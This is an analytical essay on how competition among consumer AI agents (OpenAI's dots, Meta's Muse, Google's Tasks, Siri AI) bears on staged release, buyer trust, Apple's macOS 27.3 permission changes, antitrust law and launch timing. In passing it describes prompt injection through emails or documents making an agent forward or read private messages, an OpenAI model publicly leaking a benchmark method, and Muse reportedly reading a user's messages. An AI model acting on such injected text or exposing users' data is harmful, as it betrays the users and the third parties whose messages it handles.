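OpenAI's first computer-use agent, Operator, fits the argument from learning well. The *Operator System Card* says that OpenAI started with a limited group to monitor real use closely and strengthen safeguards before a broader release. In January 2025 that group was Pro subscribers in the United States, and ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* reports that OpenAI would not widen access until it was confident in the agent's "safety and usability at scale". *GPT Agent Is Standing By* reports that on 17 July 2025, less than six months later, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator's abilities with other tools, to Pro, Plus and Team users.

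Dots have spread faster. OpenAI opened them to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan on 2 December, about nine weeks after launching them on two more expensive plans. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), that same day dots gained the ability to sign in to websites with a user's saved logins. OpenAI therefore didn't try out one of their riskier abilities with the smaller group of users before giving it to the larger one. A high price also limits the number of early users without selecting people who are good at spotting an agent's mistakes or who have little to lose from them.

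The company is more likely to learn of some kinds of failure than others. The consultant will complain if her agent books the wrong train. If it copies her remark about fees into a message to the client, she may never find out, and the client has no reason to report it to OpenAI. If the company hears of only one failure in ten, it would need about 30 weeks in the example above, instead of three, for a 95% chance of learning about the fault. By then the fault would have occurred about 30 times.

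Some business customers want OpenAI to discard their data as soon as it has processed them, which would leave little to examine after a failure. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) describes a system, which OpenAI is previewing, designed to monitor for risky activity while still discarding the data. If the system works, it will ease a conflict between the arguments for staged release and customer trust, since the privacy that attracts customers can hide the failures a company hopes to learn from.

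For the stakes to be low, someone must also be able to reverse the harm. A train company may refund a wrong ticket, but a message can't be taken back once a client has read it. The public post by OpenAI's long-running model shows how little time there may be to prevent a leak from spreading. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method it contained. Six successive record entries cite the post, including one from Opus 4.7, a model made by Anthropic. The leak helped other researchers and did no obvious damage, but a leaked contract or medical letter could spread just as fast.

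An agent released to a small group of users can still harm many other people. With ten thousand users, it can write to many times that number of people. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the break-in at Hugging Face began in an internal test.

Finally, experience with today's agents helps make later ones safer only if they are similar. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, sees big advantages in iterative deployment but thinks its biggest danger is that developers will fail to anticipate a sudden change when the situation is most dangerous. OpenAI accepts part of this point. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day before dots went on sale, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue training the most advanced models. The proposal covers training,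 not the sale of assistants, but it would require some evidence of safety before developers can learn from a model's use.

### What buyers can know about safety

The argument from customer trust holds only if people can tell a safe agent from an unsafe one. In the two-company game, waiting became the better choice once failures drove enough customers to the more careful rival, but customers cannot choose that rival if they do not know which company is more careful.

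George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how good products can disappear from a market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. His main example was used cars, but the same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose a careful agent is worth £20 a month to a customer and costs £16 to provide, while a careless one is worth £10 and costs £8. If customers could tell them apart, both would sell at a profit. If they can't, and half the agents on offer are careful, a customer will pay at most the average value of £15. The careful company loses money at that price, so it leaves the market or cuts its testing. Customers then realise that only careless agents remain and will pay no more than £10. The careful agent is gone, even though customers valued the extra care at £10 a month and it cost only £8 to provide.

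People may buy a car only once in several years, but they use an agent every day and will soon notice if it often picks the wrong train. Experience is a poor guide to rare failures, though. If an agent fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, someone who gives it 1,000 tasks a year has about a 1% chance of meeting such a failure that year. With an agent ten times safer, the chance is about 0.1%. At least 99% of such users of either agent will see no such failure that year, so they can't tell from experience which one they have. They can't learn much from price either, because Google gives its agent away and Siri AI comes with the phone.

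The companies know much more about how their models behave than their customers do. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, outside evaluators generally cannot see private conversations, so the most informative evidence about leading models' behaviour is often available only to the laboratories that built them. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Ordinary buyers will benefit if the assessors publish findings that help them compare OpenAI with Google or Apple, but a pilot at one company cannot provide that comparison by itself.

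Akerlof also discussed remedies, including guarantees and brand names. A brand gives a company something to lose, which is the best reason to take Apple's claim seriously. Apple sells expensive devices to people who keep them for years, so if its agent leaked their messages, it could lose much more than subscriptions to the agent. But the threat of losing customers works only when a failure becomes public and people connect it to the right company. If a booking goes wrong after passing through Siri AI, a travel app and an airline, the user may not know which of them to blame.

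### Surveys of trust in agents

Surveys from 2026 show that many people hesitate to let an agent spend their money. In January, Gartner (2026) asked 322 American consumers whether they would let AI make purchase decisions. No more than 11% were willing, even for cheap categories such as household supplies, though 31% would let AI narrow down their choices of household supplies. The marketing company Quad found more trust, with 39% of Americans trusting agents to make everyday purchases and 34% comfortable with AI-driven purchases of larger items (Russell, *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption*).

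By contrast, ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026) reports a survey by the marketing agency Croud in which 69% of Americans said they would let AI buy something for them without approving the individual transaction. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. Someone who would let an agent reorder washing powder but nothing else could count towards Croud's 69%, and might still tell Gartner that they want to make purchase decisions themselves. None of these percentages reliably predicts how many people will use agents.

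Whose agent people would choose matters more to the argument from customer trust. PYMNTS's *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy* reports that, among shoppers open to using generative AI, just over one in four would most trust an autonomous agent from their digital wallet provider, and nearly one in five would most trust one from a credit card issuer. This favors Google and Apple, which both run digital wallets, over OpenAI. But these shoppers were judging companies they already knew, and their answers don't show whether they would notice that one agent was safer than another. Russell's *Survey: Majority of consumers don't trust AI to make purchases for them* reports that 46.5% of respondents to a Riskified survey trusted no company to manage purchases for them. Riskified sells fraud prevention, so it benefits when shoppers and retailers worry.

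Payments from sellers could also damage trust. Three quarters of the people in Quad's survey said they would trust an agent less if brands' payments influenced its recommendations. That is a problem for any company that hopes to rely on commissions, and it gives competitors a reason to advertise that they take none. Customers would still have to find out which brands were paying which companies.

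These surveys asked people what they would do, and none followed people who moved from one agent to another. What people actually do gives the argument less support. Muse was still near the top of Apple's App Store in November, by which time The Straits Times had also reported on its early safety mishaps. Some people may use it for restaurant ideas but keep it away from their bank. Still, any worries its users had did not stop them from trying it.

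Safety can also be slow to win customers. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* notes that Apple Pay offered better security, speed and convenience, yet it took more than a decade before one in four American online adults had used it for a purchase in the previous three months. A company deciding whether to spend another two months on testing can't wait that long for the testing to win customers. The evidence so far shows more clearly that distrust limits which tasks people give to agents than that it determines which agent they use.

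### Opt-in access, spending limits and incident reports

Defenders of early release answer these objections partly by pointing to agents' built-in controls. Nobody has to use a dot, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) emphasises that owners choose which apps to connect and can write rules about what the dot may do. People can start with a calendar and add a payment card once they trust the agent, in effect staging the release for themselves.

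Consent of this kind means less when people don't understand what they are agreeing to. Another post on OpenAI's alignment blog, about its coding agent Codex, notes that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise or are tired of reviewing requests. A single approval can also last beyond the task at hand. Xcelcor explains that once the owner approves a saved login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the browser's cookies. OpenAI warns that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it. The consultant's client, who will receive whatever the agent sends, has not consented to any of this.

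Spending limits are a stronger reply because they work even when the user isn't paying attention. With a limit of £100 per task, the ten failures expected in a million tasks can cost users at most £1,000 in direct spending. A company could easily refund that, and promising to do so would be the kind of guarantee Akerlof had in mind, because a careless company would find the promise expensive to keep. People respond to such protection. Retail Dive reports that 42% of American millennials would let an agent buy things within a $250 budget if they could return them within seven days, compared with about a third without that right. However, spending limits don't limit the damage from a message sent to the wrong person.

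Published incident reports give buyers direct evidence of quality they can't otherwise see. One example, OpenAI's account of its long-running model, is more candid than a buyer would normally expect from a company describing its own product. But a company that reports its failures when its rivals don't may look the least safe. Reports also need to state how much the agent was used. Twelve serious incidents in ten million tasks is a far better record than three in 100,000, but a buyer who saw only the incident totals would pick the worse agent.

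## The view that safety rules also protect platform owners from rivals

Buyers who can't tell a careful agent from a careless one may want someone else to check for them. On a phone or laptop, the checker is usually the platform owner, such as Apple or Google, which already decides what apps may read and do. Companies that run browsers and large websites have similar power over agents that work on web pages. A rule that keeps out a dangerous agent can also hold back a rival's agent while the platform owner builds its own.

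Many critics who make this argument accept that the dangers are real. They object that a company competing to supply agents also writes its competitors' safety rules, and that outsiders can't tell whether safety or competition motivated a particular rule. If they are right, a strict rule isn't always a sign of caution, and an agent may be slow to reach users for reasons unrelated to its safety. Platform owners reply that an agent with broad access to a device is dangerous no matter who made it.

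Even small obstacles can drive away many of a rival's customers. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a company makes competing products more expensive or less convenient instead of improving its own. Suppose 5% of people give up at each step of setting up an agent. About 81% would complete four steps but only 49% would complete 14, so the longer process would leave the agent with about two fifths fewer new users, while a preinstalled assistant that skips the process would lose none.

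OpenAI has some experience of this. Apple added ChatGPT to Siri in December 2024, but users had to opt in through several steps. MacRumors' *ChatGPT in Siri 'Persistently Underperforming,' Says OpenAI* (2026) describes a court filing in which OpenAI called the results disappointing. OpenAI made the filing in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk's AI company, which accuses Apple and OpenAI of using the ChatGPT deal to shut out competitors, so OpenAI benefits from showing that the deal brought it little.

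### What changes in macOS 27.3

Two Mac permissions matter most to agents. Full Disk Access lets an app read protected files, including mail, messages and browsing history. Device Control and Data Access lets an app operate other apps, which an agent needs for computer use.

In macOS 27.2, a single permission covers device control. An app that has it can, in Apple's words, "view and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor your keyboard". It can also record the screen and control any other app. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) quotes a report that Apple is splitting this permission in two. Accessibility will be for assistive technology, such as software for people who can't use a mouse. Agents and other automation tools will need System & App Protection Override, which lets the user choose which apps each tool may control. For example, a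 user could let an agent work in Mail but not in Messages.

Full Disk Access gets a similar choice, but granting everything takes many more steps. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the process in the second test version, which Apple released on 16 November. The default button lets the user choose folders. To give an app the whole disk, the user must click "Bypass System Protections", then a separate red button for each type of data the app could reach, then another button to turn on access, and finally enter a password and confirm. A red stop sign then stays beside the app's name in the settings. Apps that have tried to open protected folders also no longer seem to appear in the list automatically, and users can no longer drag an app into it.

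For someone who wants ChatGPT to use the computer, The Straits Times counts 14 steps in the test version, up from four.

The new process applies only to new requests, so existing permissions stay valid, and makers of backup and assistive apps can ask Apple for an exemption, according to *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). The change therefore does least for people who have already given an agent full access without understanding what that meant. It also favours agents that reached the Mac early over newcomers. Companies that expect a platform owner to tighten its rules therefore have another reason to launch quickly, so that as many users as possible grant permission first.

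Apple has since made the narrower option easier to use. In the November version, an app could not request specific folders or find out which ones the user had chosen, so its developer had to write instructions and send people to the settings. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) reports that in early December Apple added Private Folders, which lets an app request particular sensitive folders instead of the whole disk. *macOS 27.3 Beta 3 Lets You Give Apps Access to Specific Private Folders* (Levytam, 2026) adds that the new prompts show how many emails or messages the app could reach, which may be more informative to the consultant than another red button.

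These limits would contain many accidents and some attacks. If the consultant confines her agent to the folder for one project, it can't read her saved messages, even if a document contains a hidden instruction to do so. Limits on apps protect her less when the app is a web browser, because an agent that controls it can reach her bank, her webmail and every other site where she is signed in. If she lets the agent control Mail, a prompt injection in one email could still make it forward others.

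### Apple's reasons and its critics' complaints

Apple announced the tighter controls on 2 October, saying that users would be able to grant Full Disk Access only "with very explicit user action", according to Bloomberg's *Apple to Tighten Mac Data Controls in Guard Against AI Agents* (2026). In the statement, reproduced in Heer's *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (2026), Apple warns that some developers expose everything on a user's system without the user fully understanding this, and that the danger will grow as agents become more capable and autonomous. Apple also points out that access to a communication app can compromise the privacy of the people the user writes to. This point is harder for critics to answer because those people never agreed to let an agent read their messages.

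Heer thinks the statement responds to a journalist's complaint that Meta's Muse had read his private messages without permission. The facts are disputed, and a developer who tried to reproduce the incident concluded that, if Muse did upload the messages, the journalist must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. But if he did so without realising what it covered, his case illustrates the problem Apple describes.

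Apple also said that Full Disk Access exists so that backup apps can work. Voorhees (2026) calls this "nonsense" in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*. The apps with this permission on Voorhees's Mac include launchers, a news reader, a football game from Apple's subscription service and Apple's own image editor. Voorhees still thinks Apple's concern about agents is well founded.

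According to The Straits Times, some AI companies, which it doesn't name, see the longer process as an attempt to slow down competitors. Heer doubts that the process is meant to protect Siri, but worries that platform owners will still use privacy and security arguments to limit competition. Heer thinks lawmakers should set such rules. Heer also partly blames Apple's existing restrictions for Siri's long decline, because rivals able to replace Siri might have forced Apple to improve it sooner.

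Apple advertised for people to build its own agent in the same week that it released the 14-step version, which looks bad but is weak evidence of motive. In *New popups to manage*, dmccluskey (2026), an administrator of company Macs, was already asking on 13 August how to deal with new device-control warnings in a test version of macOS 27, three months before the advertisements and the month before Muse came out. Apple may have been planning its agent by then too.

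### Telling protection from obstruction

Outsiders can examine what a rule does more easily than why a company made it. A rule meant for protection should make a known kind of attack harder and burden honest apps no more than that protection requires. It should also apply to the platform owner's own agent unless there is a safety reason to exempt it.

Apple does worst on equal treatment. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, notes that Siri AI can reach as much as an app with Full Disk Access but doesn't go through the same process or appear in the same list. Heer adds that Siri has access to an app unless the user excludes it. Rivals start without access and have to ask for it.

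Apple has a partial defence. It wrote the operating system, so anyone who uses a Mac already relies on Apple not to steal their files, and a warning screen about Siri wouldn't change that. This defence covers the risk that an agent's maker will misuse data, but not prompt injection, because hidden text in an email can mislead an honest company's agent as well as a dishonest one's. The danger from prompt injection depends on how much the agent can do after reading the email. Siri AI can do less than ChatGPT or Muse and always asks before a destructive action, so lighter treatment may be reasonable for now. It will be much harder to justify once Apple has an agent that browses and clicks for itself. If that agent can skip the 14 steps, the case that Apple is obstructing rivals will be strong.

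One change in macOS 27 closely fits a known attack. Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* quotes a developer's observation that Apple has moved the file in which the Mac records users' privacy choices. An attacker with Full Disk Access can therefore no longer edit that file to give a hostile program more permissions, and the change adds no extra clicks for users.

The warning screens address a different problem, in which users grant access without understanding it because a criminal tricked them or an app's explanation was poor. A separate confirmation for mail, messages and browsing history at least shows users which data they are exposing. But the screens do nothing about prompt injection once the user has given permission, and they may train people to click without reading, as repeated approval prompts do. The loss of drag and drop is harder to connect to an attack. It may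 hinder malware that coaches victims through the settings, but it also hinders honest developers who guide users through the same steps.

Apple's own products suggest that a less restrictive design could work. A company that manages its employees' devices can now combine an app's permissions in one prompt, which shows the organisation's name and its reason for asking. Apple says an employee who selects "Allow" sees no further prompts, even if the permissions include Accessibility. The comparison isn't exact, because an employer's technical staff have presumably vetted the app, and a home user can't count on that. But a stated reason and a short list of what the app needs would also help the home user. Private Folders is a step in that direction, and Apple added it within three weeks, which suggests that the November version was stricter than necessary.

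Another milder option would be read-only access, which Tsai found missing from the November version. An agent could then search the consultant's files but couldn't delete or change them. This wouldn't prevent a leak.

Narrower permissions may even help Apple's competitors. Viticci argues that people who don't trust Meta or OpenAI with a whole Mac might accept those companies' agents if they could limit the agents to a few folders. That depends on the companies designing their agents to work with partial access. If an agent won't start without access to the whole disk, users would have to go back to the long process, and the agent's maker would be partly to blame for the inconvenience.

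### OpenAI's way round the app stores

A company that depends on platform owners can also try to reduce that dependence. OpenAI wants people to find and use other companies' apps inside ChatGPT, where Apple and Google have less control through their app stores. As Parekh explains, ChatGPT will suggest an app during a conversation when one might help, and the user can connect and use it immediately. Developers can build interactive panels that open inside ChatGPT. "Sign in with ChatGPT" extends OpenAI's reach to outside services such as the note-taking app Notion. OpenAI has also opened a marketplace with more than 30 partners, where business customers can spend part of the money they have already committed to OpenAI.

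If the consultant asked ChatGPT about trains to Manchester, it could suggest the train company's app and let her change the ticket within the conversation, so she might never visit the App Store. OpenAI had tried twice before to distribute apps, first with a store for customised chatbots, promised in 2023, and then with apps inside ChatGPT in 2025. The newest version is the most complete, but it still has no payment system for developers, and most people open ChatGPT on devices that run Apple, Google or Microsoft software.

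The phone OpenAI is developing, with its own operating system, would remove that last dependence. Webster (2026), in *Why OpenAI, Amazon and Apple Want to Be Your Smartphone*, reported in May that Amazon was building a phone as well. On its own device, OpenAI could give its agent the kind of access that Siri has on an iPhone, but it would first have to persuade people to change phones, which is much more to ask of them than making 14 clicks.

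OpenAI is also becoming a gatekeeper. It now reviews developers' plugins before ChatGPT users can get them, much as Apple reviews apps. A review can catch a plugin that steals data or hides instructions for the agent, but it could also delay a travel company's plugin that competes with something dots do. The questions about equal treatment and less restrictive design apply to OpenAI as well as Apple.

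Airbnb's Brian Chesky, a close friend of Sam Altman, thinks OpenAI's approach is too limited. He kept Airbnb out when OpenAI first opened ChatGPT to apps in 2025, and told Altman that an app store like the iPhone's would need a full set of developer tools and an operating system. Without them, much of what the Airbnb app does would have no equivalent inside ChatGPT. ChatGPT can list flats in a conversation, but that is a poor way to compare photographs, maps and cancellation terms. Chesky wants agents to have interfaces as rich as those of apps, apps to have their own agents, and all of them to work together through common standards. "It's really up to Apple or Google, or somebody, to build a new platform," he told TechCrunch.

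Airbnb has an interest in this outcome. If a general agent chose people's accommodation, Airbnb would be one supplier among many, whereas an Airbnb agent on a shared platform would keep its own customers. The technical argument still has some merit. Today's permissions are designed for apps used by a person, and Apple's difficulties with Full Disk Access come partly from applying them to software that makes its own decisions. An operating system for agents could include narrower permissions from the start, such as access to one email thread for one hour. But whoever built it would have even more power over rivals than Apple and Google have now.

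### Lawsuits and European rules

In March 2024, before cross-app agents were on sale, the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple for maintaining a smartphone monopoly, partly by denying outside developers access to features and hardware. The complaint calls Apple's privacy and security justifications an "elastic shield" that stretches or shrinks to suit its business. One of its examples is "super apps", which offer many services in one place and make it easier to leave the iPhone because they work the same way on any phone. A cross-app agent could also make it easier to switch. Apple denies breaking the law and argues that the case would let the government design people's technology. In June 2025 Judge Julien Neals refused to dismiss the case, clearing the way towards a trial. The suit is about phones and doesn't cover the Mac's permissions.

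Congress could act without waiting for the courts. In June 2026, senators from both parties reintroduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which aims to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products. Apple argued strongly against the bill the same day, according to Mendes (2026) in *Bipartisan lawmakers reintroduce bill to limit Big Tech gatekeeping, Apple shoots back*.

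The European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires Apple and Google to let other companies use, free of charge, the same operating system features that their own services use. Apple and Google may restrict this access to protect the integrity of the system, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. The burden of proof is on the platform owner, so Apple would have to show why 14 steps are necessary. However, the law's obligations for Apple cover the iPhone and iPad but not the Mac, so they don't apply to the clearest dispute about agents so far.

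The European Commission has begun to specify what the duty requires. In March 2025 it told Apple which iPhone features it must open to other companies' watches, headphones and similar devices. That decision, which Apple challenged in court, didn't cover assistants. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings on how Google must give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses, and gave itself six months to finish. Google objected that more rules would harm privacy, security and innovation. Google is defending its control of Android with much the same argument that Apple uses on the Mac, where Google's agent must ask for permission.

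The issue also arises with websites. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can shop for its user. Amazon accuses Perplexity of sending the agent into customers' accounts without Amazon's consent and disguising it as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argues that an agent working for a customer should have the same rights as the customer, and that Amazon mainly wants people to see its adverts.

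American computer crime law forbids access to a computer without authorisation, so an agent's legality depends largely on whether the customer or the website has to give it. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled in Facebook's case against Power Ventures that users' permission was not enough once Facebook had told the company to stay away. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon at a preliminary stage and ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of customers' accounts. The same appeals court suspended the order later that month while it considered Perplexity's challenge.

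If Amazon's position prevails, a user's consent won't be enough to let an agent enter their account on a site that has forbidden the agent. That would affect dots, which can now sign in to websites with saved logins. Amazon doesn't hold its own Buy for Me feature to the same standard. The feature buys goods from other retailers' sites, and early in 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking them.

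### Whether forced access would make agents less safe

An order to open a phone to rival assistants could increase both competition and security risk, since each depends on how many companies can read and act across a user's apps. In December 2024, Apple published a paper on 15 requests that Meta had made under the Digital Markets Act, warning that granting all of them could let Meta read users' messages and emails, scan their photos and log their passwords. Meta replied that Apple defends itself by citing privacy whenever someone accuses it of anticompetitive behaviour.

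Having more assistants doesn't necessarily increase harm. Suppose each assistant has a 2% chance per year of leaking its users' messages. If all the consultant's contacts use the same one, everything she has written to them has a 2% chance of leaking at once. If they divide evenly among five, the chance of at least one leak rises to nearly 10%, but each leak exposes only a fifth of her messages, so the expected loss is the same. It would rise only if the new assistants were less secure than the old one, and it would fall if competition made them all more secure.

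A platform owner's best reply is that forced access lets in the least careful company along with the rest. Users may not be able to spot that company, and their contacts have no say in which companies get access. Unlike a decision about market access, which a regulator can reverse after a year, a leak of messages can't be undone. The platform owner would probably get much of the blame, since people tend to see a leak from their iPhone as Apple's failure.

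Rivals can answer that agents refused official access will work through the user's screen instead, or through a cloud computer that holds the user's passwords, where the platform owner can limit very little. Official access could let the consultant's agent change a single booking, while an agent without it may need to see everything on her screen. Blocking agents on websites similarly gives their makers a reason to disguise them, because agents that identify themselves honestly are the easiest to block.

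Both replies suggest giving agents access with conditions. An agent would have to pass security tests, accept narrow permissions and lose its access after a serious failure, and the platform owner's agent would have to meet the same standard. Choosing who does the testing would be difficult. Apple and Google know their systems best but compete with the companies whose agents they would be judging, and the Digital Markets Act doesn't set up an independent body to certify agents.

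## Whether rivals' launches moved release dates and shortened testing

A company that fears launching late may not want to spend time on security tests. If competition has affected cross-app agents, a rival's launch should have led a company to release its own agent sooner, offer it to more people, charge less for it or test it for less time. Releasing an agent sooner or testing it for less time leaves more faults in it, while a wider or cheaper release exposes more people to whatever faults remain.

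| Date | Company | Step | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2024 | Apple | Promises that Siri will act in and across apps | Nobody yet |
| 11 December 2024 | Google | Shows Project Mariner, an agent that works in the Chrome browser | Selected testers |
| 23 January 2025 | OpenAI | Operator | Pro subscribers in the US, at $200 a month |
| 7 March 2025 | Apple | Postpones the Siri actions | Nobody yet |
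| 20 May 2025 | Google | Widens access to Project Mariner | US subscribers to a plan costing about $250 a month |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Pro, Plus and Team subscribers |
| 21 October 2025 | OpenAI | Atlas, a browser with an agent mode | Mac users; agent mode for paying subscribers |
| 12 January 2026 | Apple and Google | Announce that Gemini will underlie Apple's models | Not a product |
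| 28 January 2026 | Google | Agent browsing in Chrome | Paying subscribers in the US |
| May 2026 | Google | Gemini Spark | Paying subscribers |
| June 2026 | Apple | Announces Siri AI for iOS 27 | iPhone users from the autumn |
| 8 September 2026 | Meta | Muse | Anyone in the US, with a free tier |
| 29 September 2026 | OpenAI | Dots | Pro and Business Premium subscribers |
| October 2026 | Google | Renames Spark as Tasks in Gemini | Paying subscribers |
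| 3 November 2026 | Apple | Opens custom Siri actions for testing | Developers |
| 17 November 2026 | Google | Makes Tasks free and adds calls and purchases | Users in six countries |
| Mid-November 2026 | Apple | Advertises for staff to build a full agent | Nobody before the end of 2027 |
| 2 December 2026 | OpenAI | Extends dots to a cheaper plan | Plus subscribers |

OpenAI and Google have taken turns going first. Google showed Project Mariner 43 days before OpenAI released Operator, and OpenAI released Atlas 99 days before Google put an agent into Chrome. In the autumn of 2026, both came after Meta. OpenAI launched dots 21 days after Meta's Muse, and Google made Tasks free 70 days after Muse.

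### Why the order of launches proves little

Those gaps could arise even if the companies weren't responding to each other, because launches in this market are now so frequent that most of them closely follow somebody else's. If a company's rivals, including start-ups, released eight notable agents or upgrades a year at random times, a launch on any given day would have about a 37% chance of coming within 21 days after one of theirs, and about a 78% chance of coming within 70 days, even if the company ignored its rivals.

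The order of launches can mislead about whether one company hurried a release in response to another. On 13 November 2024, four weeks before Google showed Project Mariner, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to release Operator in January. Similarly, Google announced in September 2025 that agent features would come to Chrome in the following months, so Atlas, which appeared in October, can't have given Google the idea.

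OpenAI could have released Operator sooner. It waited about three months after its rival Anthropic began offering computer use to developers in October 2024. The Information reported in early January 2025 that worry about prompt injection was one reason OpenAI had not yet released an agent.

Companies can also race against a product that nobody has launched yet, because they hear about each other's plans from the press, former colleagues and job advertisements. The Information reported in October 2024 that Google was preparing a browser agent for December. If OpenAI chose January for Operator partly because of Google's plans, competition affected the date even though Operator was already in development when Google showed Mariner. Launch dates alone can't show whether this happened, so statements by the companies' leaders are more useful.

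### What leaders told their staff

A memo Sam Altman sent to OpenAI's staff on 1 December 2025 is the clearest evidence that a rival's launch can change the company's plans within days. In it he declared a "code red", thirteen days after Google released Gemini 3, which beat ChatGPT on several benchmarks. Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, when ChatGPT seemed to threaten its search business (Goldman, 2025).

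Sam Altman's "code red" at OpenAI delayed work on agents, the opposite of what the argument about racing would suggest. Altman wanted a "surge" of effort on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) lists shopping agents among the delayed projects, along with Pulse, a version of the assistant meant to act without waiting for a request. Altman asked for improvements including personalisation, image generation, speed and reliability.

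Agents and chatbots need the same engineers and computers, so a company may have to delay its agents when a rival threatens its main product. Ten months later, agents were the product getting the most attention, and reacting to rivals could by then have led companies to release them sooner.

The memo may have affected the testing of models more than the testing of agents. Ten days after the memo, OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped but were not the reason for releasing it that week. Such a model takes longer than ten days to build, so Simo was probably right that OpenAI had already planned the release. OpenAI could still have dropped some final checks in those ten days, but there is no public record of the checks it planned or carried out during that time.

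Another internal document, an OpenAI strategy paper from late 2024, became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google over search. In it, OpenAI planned to begin turning ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" in the first half of 2025. The main reasons it gave for the timing were that new models could at last carry out agent tasks reliably and that computer use would let ChatGPT take more kinds of action. OpenAI also discussed competitors that could build the same functions into products people already used. It therefore had both technical and competitive motives before it released its first agent, but the document doesn't show that it gave up any testing because of competition.

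Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in December 2024 that 2025 would be a critical year and that the company had to move faster. He added that Google didn't always need to be first, as long as it executed well and had the best product. His remarks put pressure on staff to hurry but didn't set out a plan to match each rival's launch date.

### Dots and a date fixed in April

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September at DevDay, its annual developer conference, previously held in October or November. Brockman (2026) announced the date on X on 30 April, more than four months before Meta released Muse. Meta therefore didn't cause OpenAI to choose that day for its largest announcements of the year.

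OpenAI had also been working towards a personal agent for some time. In February, seven months before Muse, it hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of the popular open-source agent OpenClaw. Altman said Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents" (Fortune, 2026).

Muse did not look like an emergency for OpenAI at first. Three days after launch, it had about 83,000 iPhone downloads in the United States (Sunil, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch*), which put it second in the App Store but was still considered a slow start. If OpenAI began to respond only when Muse became a hit, it had less than three weeks to build an agent that runs on its own cloud computer, connects to thousands of apps and checks its own actions. Dots were much more likely to have been close to finished already.

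OpenAI could still have decided late to include dots in the conference, or to put them at the centre of it. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) cites a source at the company who said that teams had worked long hours in the preceding weeks to get more than 20 products ready, and that OpenAI had frozen nearly all major launches for two weeks so that it could present everything at DevDay. A freeze delays products that are already finished, while the long hours suggest that others were not, and the source didn't say which group dots belonged to. A fixed date can shorten testing as much as pressure from a rival can, because a team that finds a serious fault in the last week has to fix it quickly, leave the product out or release it anyway.

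Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had delayed its Astra model in August amid safety concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). That delay would also have made it harder for OpenAI to beat Muse to market with an agent built on Astra, if it had wanted to. Scribner (2026) mentions in *The 5 biggest announcements from OpenAI's blockbuster AI conference* that OpenAI withheld a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in the week of DevDay.

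OpenAI's date may even have influenced Meta. Everyone in the industry knew by May when OpenAI would make its announcements, and a company with a personal agent nearly ready had a good reason to launch it a few weeks earlier. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a product long in development that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already presented as a key next step. But Meta launched it without a confidential mode, which would stop Meta itself from seeing what happens in the user's workspace, and aimed to add one by the end of the year. Meta may have been hurrying to get ahead of OpenAI, or it may have thought the mode could wait.

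Fried (2026), in *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse*, contrasts Meta, which offered Muse to a mass market at once, with OpenAI, which first aimed dots at high-end subscribers, mostly developers. If OpenAI had been set on stopping Muse's growth, it would probably not have started with customers who pay $200 a month. It may have done so out of caution, or because of cost, since each dot needs its own computer and one of OpenAI's most expensive models. On the same day, OpenAI reduced how much new subscribers to the $200 plan could use ChatGPT, which suggests that computing power was scarce.

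Law probably also restricted the release. Dots were not available at launch in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Forlini suggests that strict privacy law in those places may be the reason, because a dot collects so much data as it learns its owner's preferences.

Rivals are more likely to have affected OpenAI's later decision to extend dots to Plus subscribers than any of its other decisions about dots. Plus subscribers got dots much sooner than they had got OpenAI's first agents, and 15 days after Google made Tasks free. OpenAI may have widened access sooner because dots worked well, because they became cheaper to run or because people were choosing Muse and Tasks instead. It had also learnt from earlier agents, so it could reasonably need less time for this one.

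### How quickly Muse grew

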